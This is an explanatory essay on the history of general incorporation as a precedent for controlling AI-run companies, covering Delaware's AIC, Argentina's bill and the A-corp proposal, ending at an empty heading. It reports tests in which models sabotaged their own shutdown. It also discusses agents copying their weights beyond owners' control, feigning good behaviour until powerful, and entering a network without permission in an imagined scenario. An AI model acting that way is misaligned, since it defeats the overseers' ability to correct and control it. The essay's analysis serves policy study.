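# General incorporation as a precedent for controlling the creation of AI agents

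## How corporations were created before and after general incorporation

General incorporation allows anyone who meets fixed conditions to form a corporation by filing a document with a public office. It is the ordinary way to start a company today, but corporations existed for centuries before it. Around 1800, people in Britain or the United States who wanted a corporation usually needed a special charter, a legislative act or Crown grant that created one named corporation and set its powers. By 1900, almost anyone could form a corporation by filing papers and paying a fee.

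Proposals made in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 would let AI agents run companies. Both those who want looser control over such agents and those who want tighter control cite the nineteenth-century move to general incorporation in support. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what a legislature decided when it granted a charter, what an official decided when he recorded a certificate, and how long the two procedures coexisted.

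### What incorporation gives a group

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. If three merchants trade as partners, the three of them own the firm's warehouse, and the firm ordinarily dissolves when one of them dies. If they form a corporation, the corporation owns the warehouse and keeps it when the shares change hands. A merchant's personal creditors can take that merchant's shares but not the warehouse.

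According to *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill 1999), a survey of incorporation in all fifty American states, the main legal benefits that corporations had over partnerships around 1800 were a life longer than the shareholders', the power to pool large amounts of capital and the power to own property. Most businesses were too small to need these benefits, but towns, churches, colleges and charities did, and American assemblies issued most of their early charters to bodies of that kind. The law did not sharply distinguish these bodies from businesses. Legislative committees in New Jersey handled petitions from towns, churches, banks and manufacturers alike until nearly 1840 (Davis 1917, *Eighteenth Century Business Corporations in the United States*).

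Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts, is now the best-known benefit of incorporation, but it arrived separately from incorporation and unevenly across states. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017), which surveys American statutes up to 1860, identifies several states that offered incorporation without it. Illinois made shareholders personally liable in 1824, as did Michigan in 1837 and Wisconsin in 1849, and California and Minnesota still imposed some form of unlimited liability in 1860. New York's law of 1811 held shareholders responsible "to the extent of their respective shares", which the state's courts eventually read as double liability, meaning that a shareholder could lose the investment and then owe up to the same amount again. A legislature can therefore grant legal personality and still make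 the owners liable for the debts. One that allows AI-run companies (legal entities whose decisions AI agents make) would also have to decide separately whether to limit their owners' liability.

### Obtaining a special charter

A special charter went through much the same process as any other act, and the people who wanted the corporation started it. According to Davis, they usually began with a petition asking permission to present a bill and giving their reasons. Sometimes a committee in one or both houses considered the petition first and consulted the project's supporters. Lobbies were not uncommon.

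Public notice came next in some states. The Maine State Legislature's *An act prescribing the time when notice shall be given upon petitions* (1859) required petitioners to publish their request for three successive weeks, in the December before the session, in a newspaper printed in the county where the corporation would be. A petition that arrived without proof of notice had to wait for the next legislature. New England towns often used this opportunity to speak for or against a proposed road or water company.

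The bill then went through three readings and a committee, and needed a vote in each house and the governor's signature. Some charters needed more than a bare majority. New York's legislators passed the charter of a water company in 1844 "by a two-third vote", and Delaware's constitution of 1831 required two-thirds of both houses for every act of incorporation. If the founders had already formed their association, the corporation existed as soon as the governor signed. If they still had to find subscribers, it existed once the subscribers had organized as the act required.

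For road, bridge and canal companies, Pennsylvania and New Jersey used a variant copied from England, in which the legislature wrote the terms and left the governor to issue the formal patent. Some companies never collected the patent, and Davis found no evidence that this harmed them. Vermont tried something similar in 1791 with a company that was to build locks on the Connecticut River at Bellows Falls, but within a year a new act gave the company corporate powers directly.

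The charters were often short. The Lansingburgh Historical Society's *Lansingburgh Dry Dock and Hydraulic Company* reproduces a dock company's charter, which opens by stating that the named founders had joined together to build docks and basins and had "prayed to be incorporated". After such an opening, a charter usually settled four matters.

- Purpose. The Maine State Legislature's *An Act to incorporate the York Manufacturing Company*, of 1831, names seven founders and permits them to manufacture cotton, wool, linen, iron, steel and paper, along with some other branches of trade. A clause of this kind is a purpose limit, and lawyers call acts outside it *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's powers.
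- Capital or property. The New York Legislature's *An Act to incorporate the Albany Hydrant Company*, the water company of 1844, fixes the capital at $100,000 in shares of $20. Other charters capped what the corporation could own.
- Duration. Delaware's constitution of 1831 held most new corporations to twenty years, with an exception for public improvements.
- Privileges. The Bellows Falls company received the exclusive right to build locks at that place and the power to take tolls. Other charters conferred a monopoly, an exemption from tax or the power of eminent domain, which is the power to take private land for compensation.

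A charter was also hard to change. The Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that an act of incorporation was a contract, so a state that altered one on its own might breach the federal constitution. Legislatures responded by writing into new charters a power to revoke them. Delaware made such a clause compulsory in 1831, according to *A Home for Corporations* (Hanrahan, 2021), a history of the state's constitutional provisions on corporations.

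In principle, elected representatives judged each project, its founders and its terms. But much of a charter could be standard text, so a special charter did not necessarily mean close scrutiny. A Massachusetts act of 1811, in the collection of the Maine State Legislature, created the Sharon Cotton Manufacturing Company by giving its name, business and town and limiting its real estate to $25,000. For the company's powers and duties, it referred to an 1809 act on manufacturing corporations in general. Hamill reports that granting charters was becoming routine by the 1840s.

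### Forming a company under a general law

A general incorporation law lets anyone who meets fixed conditions form a corporation by filing a document. American legislatures first passed such laws for churches; New York passed one for religious societies in 1784. Laws for libraries, fire companies and charities followed. In 1844, New Jersey's *An Act to incorporate benevolent and charitable associations* let any charitable association of up to five hundred people begin incorporating by electing directors at an ordinary meeting.

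Davis found only one clear case of general incorporation for business before 1800, a Massachusetts law of 1799 for companies that piped fresh water into towns. The holders of a majority of the shares applied to a local justice of the peace, who issued a warrant for a meeting. Once the owners had properly met, they were a corporation. The law gave the owners one vote per share and let the corporation hold up to $30,000 of necessary real estate.

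New York's 1811 law for manufacturers was the first general incorporation law to cover an important class of businesses. Founders filed a certificate with the state, and no legislator voted on the company. The surviving register, described in SNAC's archival catalogue entry *Incorporation certificates, 1811-1826*, records what founders had to declare: the company's name and purpose, its capital, the number of shares, the names of the trustees who would manage it for the first year, and the town and county where it would manufacture.

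The legislature still set terms, however. It restricted the law to listed industries, capped capital at $100,000, limited each company's life to twenty years and allowed at most nine directors, all of whom had to hold shares. Hilt points out that these terms closely resembled those of the special charters New York had recently been granting to manufacturers. The difference was that the legislature now made the decision once for a whole class of companies. Connecticut's law of 1837 was the first that neither listed the permitted industries nor limited companies' lifespans, though it did require an annual report to the state. Iowa went much further in 1847, allowing a single person to incorporate and arrange the management however that person pleased.

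By the end of the century the procedure looked much as it does now. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law*, of 1899, took founders through these steps:

1. At least three people agree to form a corporation for any lawful business, with a few exclusions such as banking.
2. They write a certificate giving the name, the principal office in Delaware, the nature of the business, the capital (at least $2,000 authorized and $1,000 to begin with), the original subscribers and whether the company is to last for ever. It must also give the most the company may owe, and whether the stockholders' private property will answer for its debts.
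3. They sign and seal the certificate and acknowledge it before an officer.
4. They file it with the Secretary of State, record a certified copy in the county of the principal office and pay a licence tax.

Once the founders had done this, the corporation existed from the date of filing. They could add almost any governance rule that did not conflict with state law. The legislature kept the power to amend or repeal the act, which formed part of every company's charter. Delaware could therefore change the rules for all these companies together, which had been difficult with separate charters.

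An official who receives such a certificate checks only that it is complete, not whether the business is a good idea. Some early general laws gave officials more discretion. Pennsylvania's law of 1836, which covered only certain iron manufacturers, required the attorney general and the governor to examine each certificate, and let the governor refuse one if he doubted that the enterprise was lawful or that the founders had paid in the capital. Mississippi's governor could withhold approval if he thought it expedient. Other states restricted who could file. Georgia limited its law to "free white citizens", and Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations. Hilt concludes that such laws were general only in a qualified sense. A state could adopt the filing procedure and still keep a veto or exclude people.

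### The main dates, and the decades of overlap

| Year | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Massachusetts | General law for aqueduct companies |
| 1811 | New York | General law for listed manufacturers |
| 1837 | Connecticut | General law with no list of industries |
| 1844 | Britain | Joint Stock Companies Act: incorporation by registration |
| 1845–46 | Louisiana, Iowa, New York | First state constitutional provisions against special acts |
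| 1855 | Britain | Limited Liability Act |
| 1856 | Britain | Joint Stock Companies Act: simpler registration, with limited liability available |
| 1862 | Britain | Companies Act: one consolidated law |
| 1896–97 | Delaware | Constitutional convention ends incorporation by special act |
| 1899 | Delaware | General corporation law |

In Britain, founders at first needed a royal charter or a private act of Parliament to create a corporation. An act of 1844 let them register a company with a new public registrar, in two stages, but left the members liable for its debts. Parliament added limited liability in 1855 for companies with at least twenty-five shareholders and shares of at least £10, and dropped those conditions a year later. From 1856, seven people could form a limited company by signing and registering a memorandum of association, a short document stating its name, objects and capital.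 An act of 1862 combined the law into one statute. Charters and private acts remained available throughout. Railway promoters, for example, still went to Parliament because they needed the power to buy land from unwilling owners.

General incorporation spread unevenly among the American states. Ohio passed a general law for manufacturers in 1812, New Jersey in 1816 and Illinois in 1824, but all three later repealed their laws, so in 1833 New York was again the only state with one. Hilt identified several of these early acts, which are missing from Hamill's older, widely used list. Most states passed general laws between the mid-1840s and 1860.

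A general law did not stop a legislature from granting special charters. That normally required a constitutional ban, which often came much later. Hamill calls the time between the general law and the ban the dual period. It lasted five years or less in fourteen states, but 49 years in Alabama and 64 in North Carolina. South Carolina had a general law from 1869 but did not prohibit special charters until 1970. Legislatures across the country issued nearly 20,000 special charters after 1875, by which time over ninety per cent of the states and territories had a general law. Hamill dates the real decline in special charters to about 1904.

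Some of these charters went to railways, banks and towns that the general laws did not cover. Many went to ordinary businesses that could have filed a certificate instead. Some of these businesses had advisers who knew the old process or thought a special charter carried more prestige. Others wanted terms the general law did not offer, such as wider borrowing powers, a tax exemption or relief from reporting, and their founders could still ask the legislature for them.

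Even the bans on special charters are hard to date. Evans (1948), in *The Period of the Special Charter*, lists the first constitutional provision in each state that required incorporation under general laws, beginning with Louisiana in 1845. His list includes New York in 1846, while Hamill counts New York among seven states that never prohibited special charters. They differ because New York's constitution required the legislature to use general laws except where it judged that they could not achieve a corporation's objects. Several states copied this exception, and their legislatures used it to grant many charters to companies that could have incorporated under the general law. Hamill's stricter count is therefore the better guide to what founders could still obtain. The Vermont Secretary of State's *Index to Corporations* likewise calls that state's nineteenth-century attempts to take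 incorporation away from the legislature ineffective; only a constitutional amendment in 1913 succeeded.

Delaware, which later became the leading home of American corporations, followed the same pattern. Hamill dates its first general law to 1871, but that law covered only businesses that dried, canned and prepared fruit and other local products. An 1875 amendment authorized general laws for limited types of company, and the legislature passed such laws in 1875 and 1883. Incorporating under these laws was slow, and the legislature continued to spend time on special acts. The constitutional convention of 1896–97 abolished incorporation by special act, and Hanrahan traces Delaware's later lead to that decision. The act of 1899 set out the procedure that replaced special acts.

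### Three things that "creating an AI agent" can mean

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction. It might search the web, write and run programs, send messages or spend money. Each running copy is an instance. People who propose to control the creation of AI agents can mean three different acts. To distinguish them, suppose a woman wants an agent to run an online shop.

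A person can start an instance of an AI model on her own computer or through a company that sells access to one. She can start ten more a minute later, and an agent with the right access can start further instances itself. The company may refuse her, and a legislature may outlaw what she is doing, but the software runs whether or not any public office has a record of it.

Forming a legal entity is a separate act. The shop may need a company to own the stock and sign the lease, and she cannot create one by herself, however good her software is. She has to file a document, and the company does not exist until the state accepts it. Today the entity might well be a limited liability company, a form that Wyoming introduced in 1977 and every American state had adopted by 1996, but the principle is the same as in 1811.

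She then puts the agent in charge by giving it the company's bank login and authority to order goods, set prices and answer customers, and she stops reviewing what it does. She can make or undo this private arrangement at any time after the company is formed, and the public record need not show it. Delaware's certificate of 1899 had to name the officers or persons who would conduct the corporation's affairs, but a named officer can follow an agent's instructions in everything. An agent could hold the title of director or own the shop in its own name only if the law provided for it, but it can make the decisions without such a provision.

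Of the three acts, only forming the entity needs the state. This gives the state an unusual kind of control over companies, because a corporation does not come into being if the state refuses its charter or filing. A rule against starting certain instances, or against letting an agent run a company, can be enforced only after somebody discovers that a person has broken it.

Nineteenth-century legislatures stopped approving corporations case by case, even though no corporation could be created without legislative authority. Much of the present argument about AI agents concerns starting an instance and handing an agent control of a company, both of which can happen without a legislature. What, if anything, does the history of incorporation teach about controlling those acts?

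## The case for letting anyone create an AI-run company on fixed conditions

One view is that legislatures should treat AI-run companies as they came to treat ordinary ones. Anyone who met conditions set in advance could form one, and no official could refuse. Supporters can accept that AI agents will do harm. They argue that officials make bad decisions when they decide case by case, and that courts can deal more easily with an agent that acts through a registered company than with one that does not.

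### Equal access

Officials who decide which groups may incorporate can reward their friends and hold back their critics. Bloch and Lamoreaux (2015), in *Voluntary Associations, Corporate Rights, and the State*, trace this through hundreds of American statutes and court rulings on nonprofit associations between 1750 and 1900. Most free Americans could found a club without permission, but an unincorporated club usually could not sue in its own name or hold property securely. Legislators and judges readily gave these rights to churches, schools and conventional charities, but often withheld them from groups they thought disruptive.

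In the late eighteenth century, artisans in Boston and New York asked for charters and were repeatedly refused on the ground that they were "combinations" meant to set "extravagant prices for labor". A newspaper correspondent complained that banks, by contrast, received "every attention". The New York society obtained its charter in 1792 and the Boston one in 1806. In 1816 the legislature rejected a bill to charter the New York Typographical Society, which listed better working conditions among its aims. It passed the bill two years later, after the society had dropped that aim. New York chartered thirteen labourers' benefit societies between 1790 and 1819, and eleven of the charters let the state seize the society's property if it pursued an unapproved purpose.

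Immigrants and reformers had similar trouble. New York's Council of Revision, which could veto bills, blocked a charter for a German mutual aid society and warned against encouraging "foreigners differing from the old citizens in language and manners". In New Hampshire, the Free Will Baptists easily obtained charters for their churches. But in 1833 the legislature refused to incorporate their publishing house, which printed a newspaper that most legislators regarded as abolitionist. The trustees petitioned every year until they succeeded in 1846, after the antislavery side had gained ground in the state.

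The Tammany Society, a notoriously partisan club in New York, got its charter more easily. The legislature chartered it as a charity in 1805, shortly after the society's Democratic Republican allies had won both houses, and gave it unusual freedom to run itself.

This treatment continued for decades under general incorporation laws. New York's act of 1848 opened incorporation to "benevolent, charitable, scientific and missionary societies", and officials interpreted such words to exclude unions and radical reformers. Pennsylvania's general law required a judge's approval. In 1891 the state's courts rejected one social club because its directors were all Chinese and might not keep to its declared purposes, and another because it meant to cultivate German manners and customs. A New York court refused a Jewish organization in 1896 because it planned to meet on Sundays, although other corporations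 in the city already did. As late as 1957, judges or administrators in nine states could withhold approval. Legislatures removed nearly all of these vetoes and restrictive categories in the mid-twentieth century, and today almost anyone can form a nonprofit corporation for almost any purpose.

This history suggests that a filing procedure protects unpopular founders only if the official receiving the papers has no discretion and the law contains no vague words such as "charitable". Precise conditions can still exclude people, as when Georgia restricted its law to "free white citizens". The argument from equality therefore supports conditions that are clear, relevant to the risk and the same for everyone.

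If officials chose which AI-run companies could exist, they might prefer an established technology firm to its small competitors, or refuse a campaign group that used agents to search government records for waste. Delaware's draft scheme would leave admission to a committee. Nobody has shown that such a committee would be biased, but the stated reasons for refusals in the nineteenth century rarely showed bias either. Legislators said they were protecting the public from disorder, and a committee today might give unsafe software as its reason.

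The argument has two limits. Bloch and Lamoreaux's evidence concerns nonprofit groups, and officials' objections were mostly to the groups' opinions or members. A business applicant is more likely to face lobbying by a rival, and that needs separate evidence. The argument also protects people who want to form companies but gives an AI agent no claim of its own. A legislature could require every founder of an AI-run company to buy expensive insurance without favouring anyone's friends, though a high enough price would keep out poor founders.

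### The precedent of earlier company forms

Supporters of AI-run companies also appeal to the history of company law. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) points out that the modern corporation, the series LLC and the public benefit corporation all met opposition when they were new and later came into wide use. A series LLC is one limited liability company divided into compartments, each with its own assets and debts. A public benefit corporation commits to a stated public good as well as to profit. The AIC, or artificial intelligence company, would be the next form in this line.

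John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, the company that leads Delaware's partnership with industry on the scheme. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee that admits companies to it. Both have a stake in the proposal, but their main argument does not depend on who makes it. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prohibit a company that an AI agent runs alone. If he is right, AI-run companies can operate hidden inside ordinary companies even if a legislature declines to create a new form for them. A recognized form would give an injured customer a named defendant with assets, and officials a log of what the agent did.

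They add that a ban would fail. If autonomous commerce has no lawful way to operate in the United States, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

The list of once-controversial forms is weaker evidence than it appears because it contains only forms that survived. Some legislatures widened access and later withdrew it, as Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois did with their early general laws. Wide adoption shows that founders found a form useful, but it is little evidence of how much the form harmed creditors, customers or strangers. The examples do show that opposition to a new company form is a poor predictor of its future, but they don't show that the opponents' particular fears were wrong. Testing those fears would require evidence of what happened to the companies and the people who dealt with them.

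The warning about offshore activity is more specific, but how persuasive it is depends on what a foreign AI-run company could still do in the United States. If it could open bank accounts, rent computing power and sell to American customers as easily as a domestic company, a ban would change only where it was incorporated. Moving abroad would put it at a serious disadvantage if banks and cloud providers had to turn it away.

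### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

President Javier Milei of Argentina would open the corporate form even more widely. His government sent a bill to Congress in late May 2026, according to official sources cited in Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Milei then described it in the *Financial Times*. Futurism, in a hostile account of the article, quotes him as defining non-human corporations as "entities operated by AI agents or robots", in which "human shareholders may participate, but are not required". His plan would also leave AI unregulated and keep corporate taxes low.

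Milei began with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and hoped that Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail. The company is an odd precedent for open access because it belongs to the older system of individual grants and privileges. The Dutch state created it by a charter that gave it a monopoly on trade with Asia.

Accounts of the bill differ on how far it goes. Gestión describes legal personality for companies managed by AI, while La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) refers to semi-autonomous companies. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the inspectorate that oversees companies in Buenos Aires, argued in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press had exaggerated the bill and that AI was still not a legal person in Argentina. He would make AI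 a legal person in order to regulate it. His reasoning resembles the argument from Delaware that legal form gives the state something to act on, but the Delaware argument gives that form to a company around the AI rather than to the AI itself.

Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported that the Senate was debating the measure on 24 June. "Automated companies" were one part of a broader reform, promoted by Federico Sturzenegger, that would also reduce the state's role in how companies organize themselves. Abroad, the writer Yuval Noah Harari criticized the proposal in June, and *The Economist* did so in August. Milei shared the magazine's article with apparent pride, according to La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026). On 27 September the news agency EFE still described the measure as a bill. Experts told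 the agency that it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", a phrase used in the headline of ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

A company without shareholders would depart further from precedent than one without human managers. Nineteenth-century general incorporation laws required founders, and usually shareholders, whom a court could identify. If an ownerless company harmed someone and ran out of money, there would be no owner to pursue, even if the person who set it up had been careless. An argument for open access need not include ownerless companies, and the most detailed proposal for AI-run companies rules them out.

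### The A-corp and the problem of counting agents

*How to Count AIs* (2026), by two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib), proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. Like any other corporation, it would be a legal person.

The argument begins with an imagined case from 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service based on another company's model, while a group of cheap open-source agents examines his router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist. The logs show that an agent calling itself a particular build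 of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

A court would need to know, among other things, which human is behind an AI agent's action, a link that Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity". Banks solve a similar problem when they check who their customers are. Records of the link may be missing, and a user who might be liable has a reason to obscure it. Starting another instance of an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

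"Thick identity" means sorting AI agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one will still fail because the other keeps the gains, so the court has to treat the pair as one offender. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins.

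There is some evidence that the difference affects how current models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, of whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that the survival of a copy can affect how some models behave, though staged tests are limited evidence about the goals of agents in business.

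Arbel and colleagues want both kinds of identity because they doubt that penalties for humans will be enough. An owner may be abroad, dead or penniless. Even a careful owner cannot review every decision of an agent that is useful only because it decides without supervision. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, and Arbel and colleagues want a comparable option for AI agents. They claim only that agents pursue goals and change course when the consequences change, not that agents are conscious or feel fear.

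### How the A-corp would work

A founder would have to disclose the owners when forming an A-corp, and a later change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. The company would have a unique number, because trade names are easy to confuse. Anything an AI agent did with the company's credentials would count as the company's own act. The company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a subordinate agent had acted beyond its powers, because the law would not recognize the agent as separate from the company.

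The credentials at the technical core of the proposal rely on public-key cryptography, in which a secret private key produces a digital signature and a matching public key lets anyone check it. The private key serves as a master key, so whoever holds it can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The human owner gives it to a managing agent, which can also issue and cancel narrower permissions, called tokens, that are limited by time, amount or type of action.

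Arbel and colleagues return to the home network to show how this would work. The managing agent holds the master key of "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and starts its seventeen copies. It gives each one only the authority its task requires, and does the same for the outside agents it consults. They describe five of the permissions:

| Holder | What the token allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Inspect the network settings | Cannot change them |
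| Copy 5 | Investigate optimization services | Cannot spend money on them without permission |
| Copy 12 | Authorize purchases | Up to $100 |
| Outside advisory model | View the settings and give advice | Cannot act for the company |
| Open-source agents | View nearby routers and take notes | Nothing else |

Suppose that copy 12 orders a new router for $80. The transaction would run as follows:

1. Copy 12 signs the order and presents its token.
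2. The seller's software looks up the company in a national registry, which holds the company's public key and the names of its owners.
3. The software checks that the signature is genuine and that the token covers a purchase of this size. An order for $150 would fail, as a card payment over the limit does.
4. If the order later causes trouble, investigators follow the signatures from the token to the master key, and from there to the company and its human owner.

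The seller doesn't need to know whether copy 12 is "the same" agent as copy 5, or whether it still exists the next day. Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take a fraction of a second. Web browsers already verify websites in much the same way, and office software gives employees different levels of access. The registry could also publish limits on an agent's authority, for example that it may trade only one class of asset, commit the company to no more than $10,000, or act only until a certain date. Sellers often have to guess at such limits when they deal with a human employee.

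The system limits what agents do only where someone checks their tokens. In the imagined case, the agents got into nearby networks by using default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password will not check for a token. The open-source agents' instructions, recorded in their token, were to look and take notes, but the token would not have stopped them from doing more on a device outside the system. If they had not signed their actions there, investigators would have had no signature to follow. The tokens would work best for purchases, payments and contracts, where the other side has a reason to verify them, and least well for intrusions and accidents.

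### Why an agent might respond to liability

So far the A-corp supplies thin identity. The argument that it also supplies thick identity rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money, permissions and above all compute, the processing power without which it cannot do anything. If agents can hold these resources only through an A-corp, the agent with the master key has a strong reason to protect the company's assets.

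Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the company's master key and gives it to the second, the second may spend the money on the flight to Copenhagen, and no court will reverse the purchase. The first copy will therefore offer a narrow task, such as comparing the prices of cars to the airport, and widen the permission only as it comes to trust the second. Broad authority should end up with agents that share the company's goals. Agents with different goals can still do useful work under tight limits, as employees do in an ordinary firm.

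A company that injures someone pays damages from the same assets and has less left for its goals, so the agents in charge have a reason to take precautions even if they attach no value to obeying the law. Where agents misjudge whom to trust, Arbel and colleagues expect selection to eliminate the badly organized companies, which will waste their money, lose access to compute and stop operating. They expect the surviving companies to be those whose agents work towards compatible ends.

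This argument comes from economics, and no working A-corp has yet tested it. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but it doesn't show that a model could manage a company well for several years. The argument also has a weakness that applies to companies run by people. Damages deter a company that has something to lose and expects its victims to find it, but they do much less to deter one that is nearly bankrupt or whose agents can finish their task before any lawsuit begins. Selection removes a bad company only after it has failed, when other people may already have borne the loss.

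An agent might also find resources elsewhere by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a server outside its owner's control. Arbel and colleagues compare weights without computing power to DNA in a test tube. They argue that the copy would struggle to buy that power because a seller would get better legal protection by dealing with a registered company. This argument does not cover a copy that steals computing power or buys it from a seller who chooses not to ask who is buying.

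Arbel and colleagues also discuss the fear that an agent will behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. An A-corp could speed this up by giving the agent a lawful way to grow rich. They reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, that courts can see and confiscate what a registered company owns, and that an agent with a lawful route to its goals has less to gain from abandoning the law. The reply is plausible for an agent that can pursue its goals legally. But an agent that wanted something no court would allow would have a reason to abandon the company once it no longer needed it.

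### Making the form compulsory

Arbel and colleagues think many businesses would adopt the A-corp voluntarily, because customers and lenders would want a partner with a record and assets, but they do not think voluntary adoption would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator. An agent can present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers want anonymity themselves, and others would rather not look closely at who is paying them.

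The history of trade unions supports this doubt. For years unions asked for the right to incorporate, but when Congress and several states granted it from the 1880s, most unions declined. Bloch and Lamoreaux attribute the change mainly to hostile court decisions, some of which showed that a union with legal standing was easier to sue. In 1906 the highest court in Massachusetts threw out a suit against unions of bricklayers and masons because an unincorporated association could not be a defendant. When Louis Brandeis urged the union leader Samuel Gompers to take up incorporation, Gompers replied, "No, thank you!" The unions had good reason to distrust the courts, but someone running a fraudulent agent would see the same advantage in staying unregistered.

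Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to have a valid A-corp registration. The agent would have to present its credentials, and businesses and platforms would have to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and an unregistered agent might lose access to the financial system. A lighter version would apply only to riskier fields, such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. People acting for themselves would face no new checks.

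Arbel and colleagues still need to settle who can look up a company's owner. They want ownership on a public record, but they also say a credential need not reveal the owner to the other party in ordinary dealings. They compare it to a payment card, where the bank withholds the customer's name until legal process compels disclosure. If anyone can look up a company's number and find its owner, the comparison fails. If only investigators can, the record is not public in the usual sense, and an injured person may need a court order to learn whom to sue.

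A mandate would also change what the nineteenth-century precedent can support. A manufacturer in New York in 1811 could incorporate or carry on as a partnership. Under a mandate, a person without an A-corp could not lawfully send a capable agent into the market. Refusing registration would therefore do much more harm than refusing a charter did, which strengthens the case for fixed conditions. But a mandate would also make the A-corp a required licence rather than an optional benefit, and general incorporation laws are a less direct model for that.

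The argument about offshore activity applies to mandatory registration too, since an owner who dislikes it could leave. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can enforce the rule at chokepoints such as access to American markets and to compute. If those chokepoints are strong enough to enforce a mandate, they could also enforce a ban, which weakens Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's claim that prohibition must fail. Open registration still has one practical advantage over a ban, because it gives honest operators a lawful way to stay and lets officials concentrate on those who refuse to register.

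### Careless owners, empty companies and multiplying entities

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability by default, even though it might let an owner deploy a badly supervised agent, keep the profits and avoid paying for the damage. An owner would still lose the money in the company. Courts could also make the owner pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the owner had put in too little capital, mixed the company's money with personal funds or used the company for fraud. Limited liability would not protect an owner who ordered the harmful act or negligently created the system that committed it. Arbel and colleagues think that personal liability would deter nothing, and might be unfair, where no reasonable precaution by the owner would have prevented the harm.

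That reasoning concerns only deterrence, and the victim still goes uncompensated. If neither the victim nor the owner could have prevented the accident, it is not obvious why the victim should bear the loss when the owner chose to use the agent and took the profit. Arbel and colleagues also defend limited liability as an incentive to adopt the form, but no incentive is needed once the form is compulsory. They accept that legislatures could extend owners' liability, even without limit. Several American states combined incorporation with personal liability before 1860, so open access does not depend on limited liability.

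Making owners liable is of little use if they have no money. Arbel and colleagues treat this as a reason to put assets inside the company, where a court can reach them, but the company may have no money either. Lenders and suppliers can refuse to deal with a company that has too little capital, but strangers it harms have no such choice, so they need the law to require minimum capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues propose no figure for either. The amount would have to depend on what the agents might do, since enough to cover a mistaken hotel booking would not cover a power cut.

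Owners and agents might also form a great many companies. A fleet owner could put each vehicle in its own A-corp, so that an accident put only that vehicle's value at risk. New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite on the limits of veil piercing. The injured man alleged that the defendant had divided a taxi business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone did not make the defendant personally liable, but it allowed the man to file a new complaint.

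Letting the same agents run many companies would further weaken thick identity. If one group of agents with shared goals ran fifty companies, a judgment that took all of one company's assets would leave the other forty-nine to carry on. The agents would be like the twins who do not mind which of them succeeds. Registered companies would then no longer correspond to the units that a penalty has to reach, and Arbel and colleagues rely on that correspondence to make liability work.

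They address the problem in a footnote: "Registration and capitalization costs of each new A-corp create friction." They add that splitting a business into many companies would disrupt its operations, and that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But elsewhere they note that people create subsidiaries of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible. A business trying to avoid its creditors has different reasons for choosing how many companies to form than one trying to operate smoothly.

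How much these conditions slow the creation of companies depends on the fee and the minimum capital, and legislatures can lower both. AI agents could also do much of the paperwork that now takes up a founder's time. The historical record can help test whether the remaining costs would limit the number of companies. American states switched from incorporating each company by a separate act of the legislature to issuing certificates for a fee, at different dates and on different terms. If modest costs restrain the creation of companies, incorporations should have stayed low where states charged fees and required capital, and risen mainly where states reduced those requirements.

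## The case for requiring a human who answers for every company and agent

The opposing view is that no company or AI agent should operate unless an identifiable human answers for what it does. Its supporters can accept that special charters led to favouritism. But they argue that once the states let anyone incorporate, they failed to keep the limits they had set, and corporations became more powerful than legislators had intended. On this view, allowing AI-run companies with no accountable human would repeat that mistake with software that can copy itself.

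### Brandeis on why the states dropped their limits

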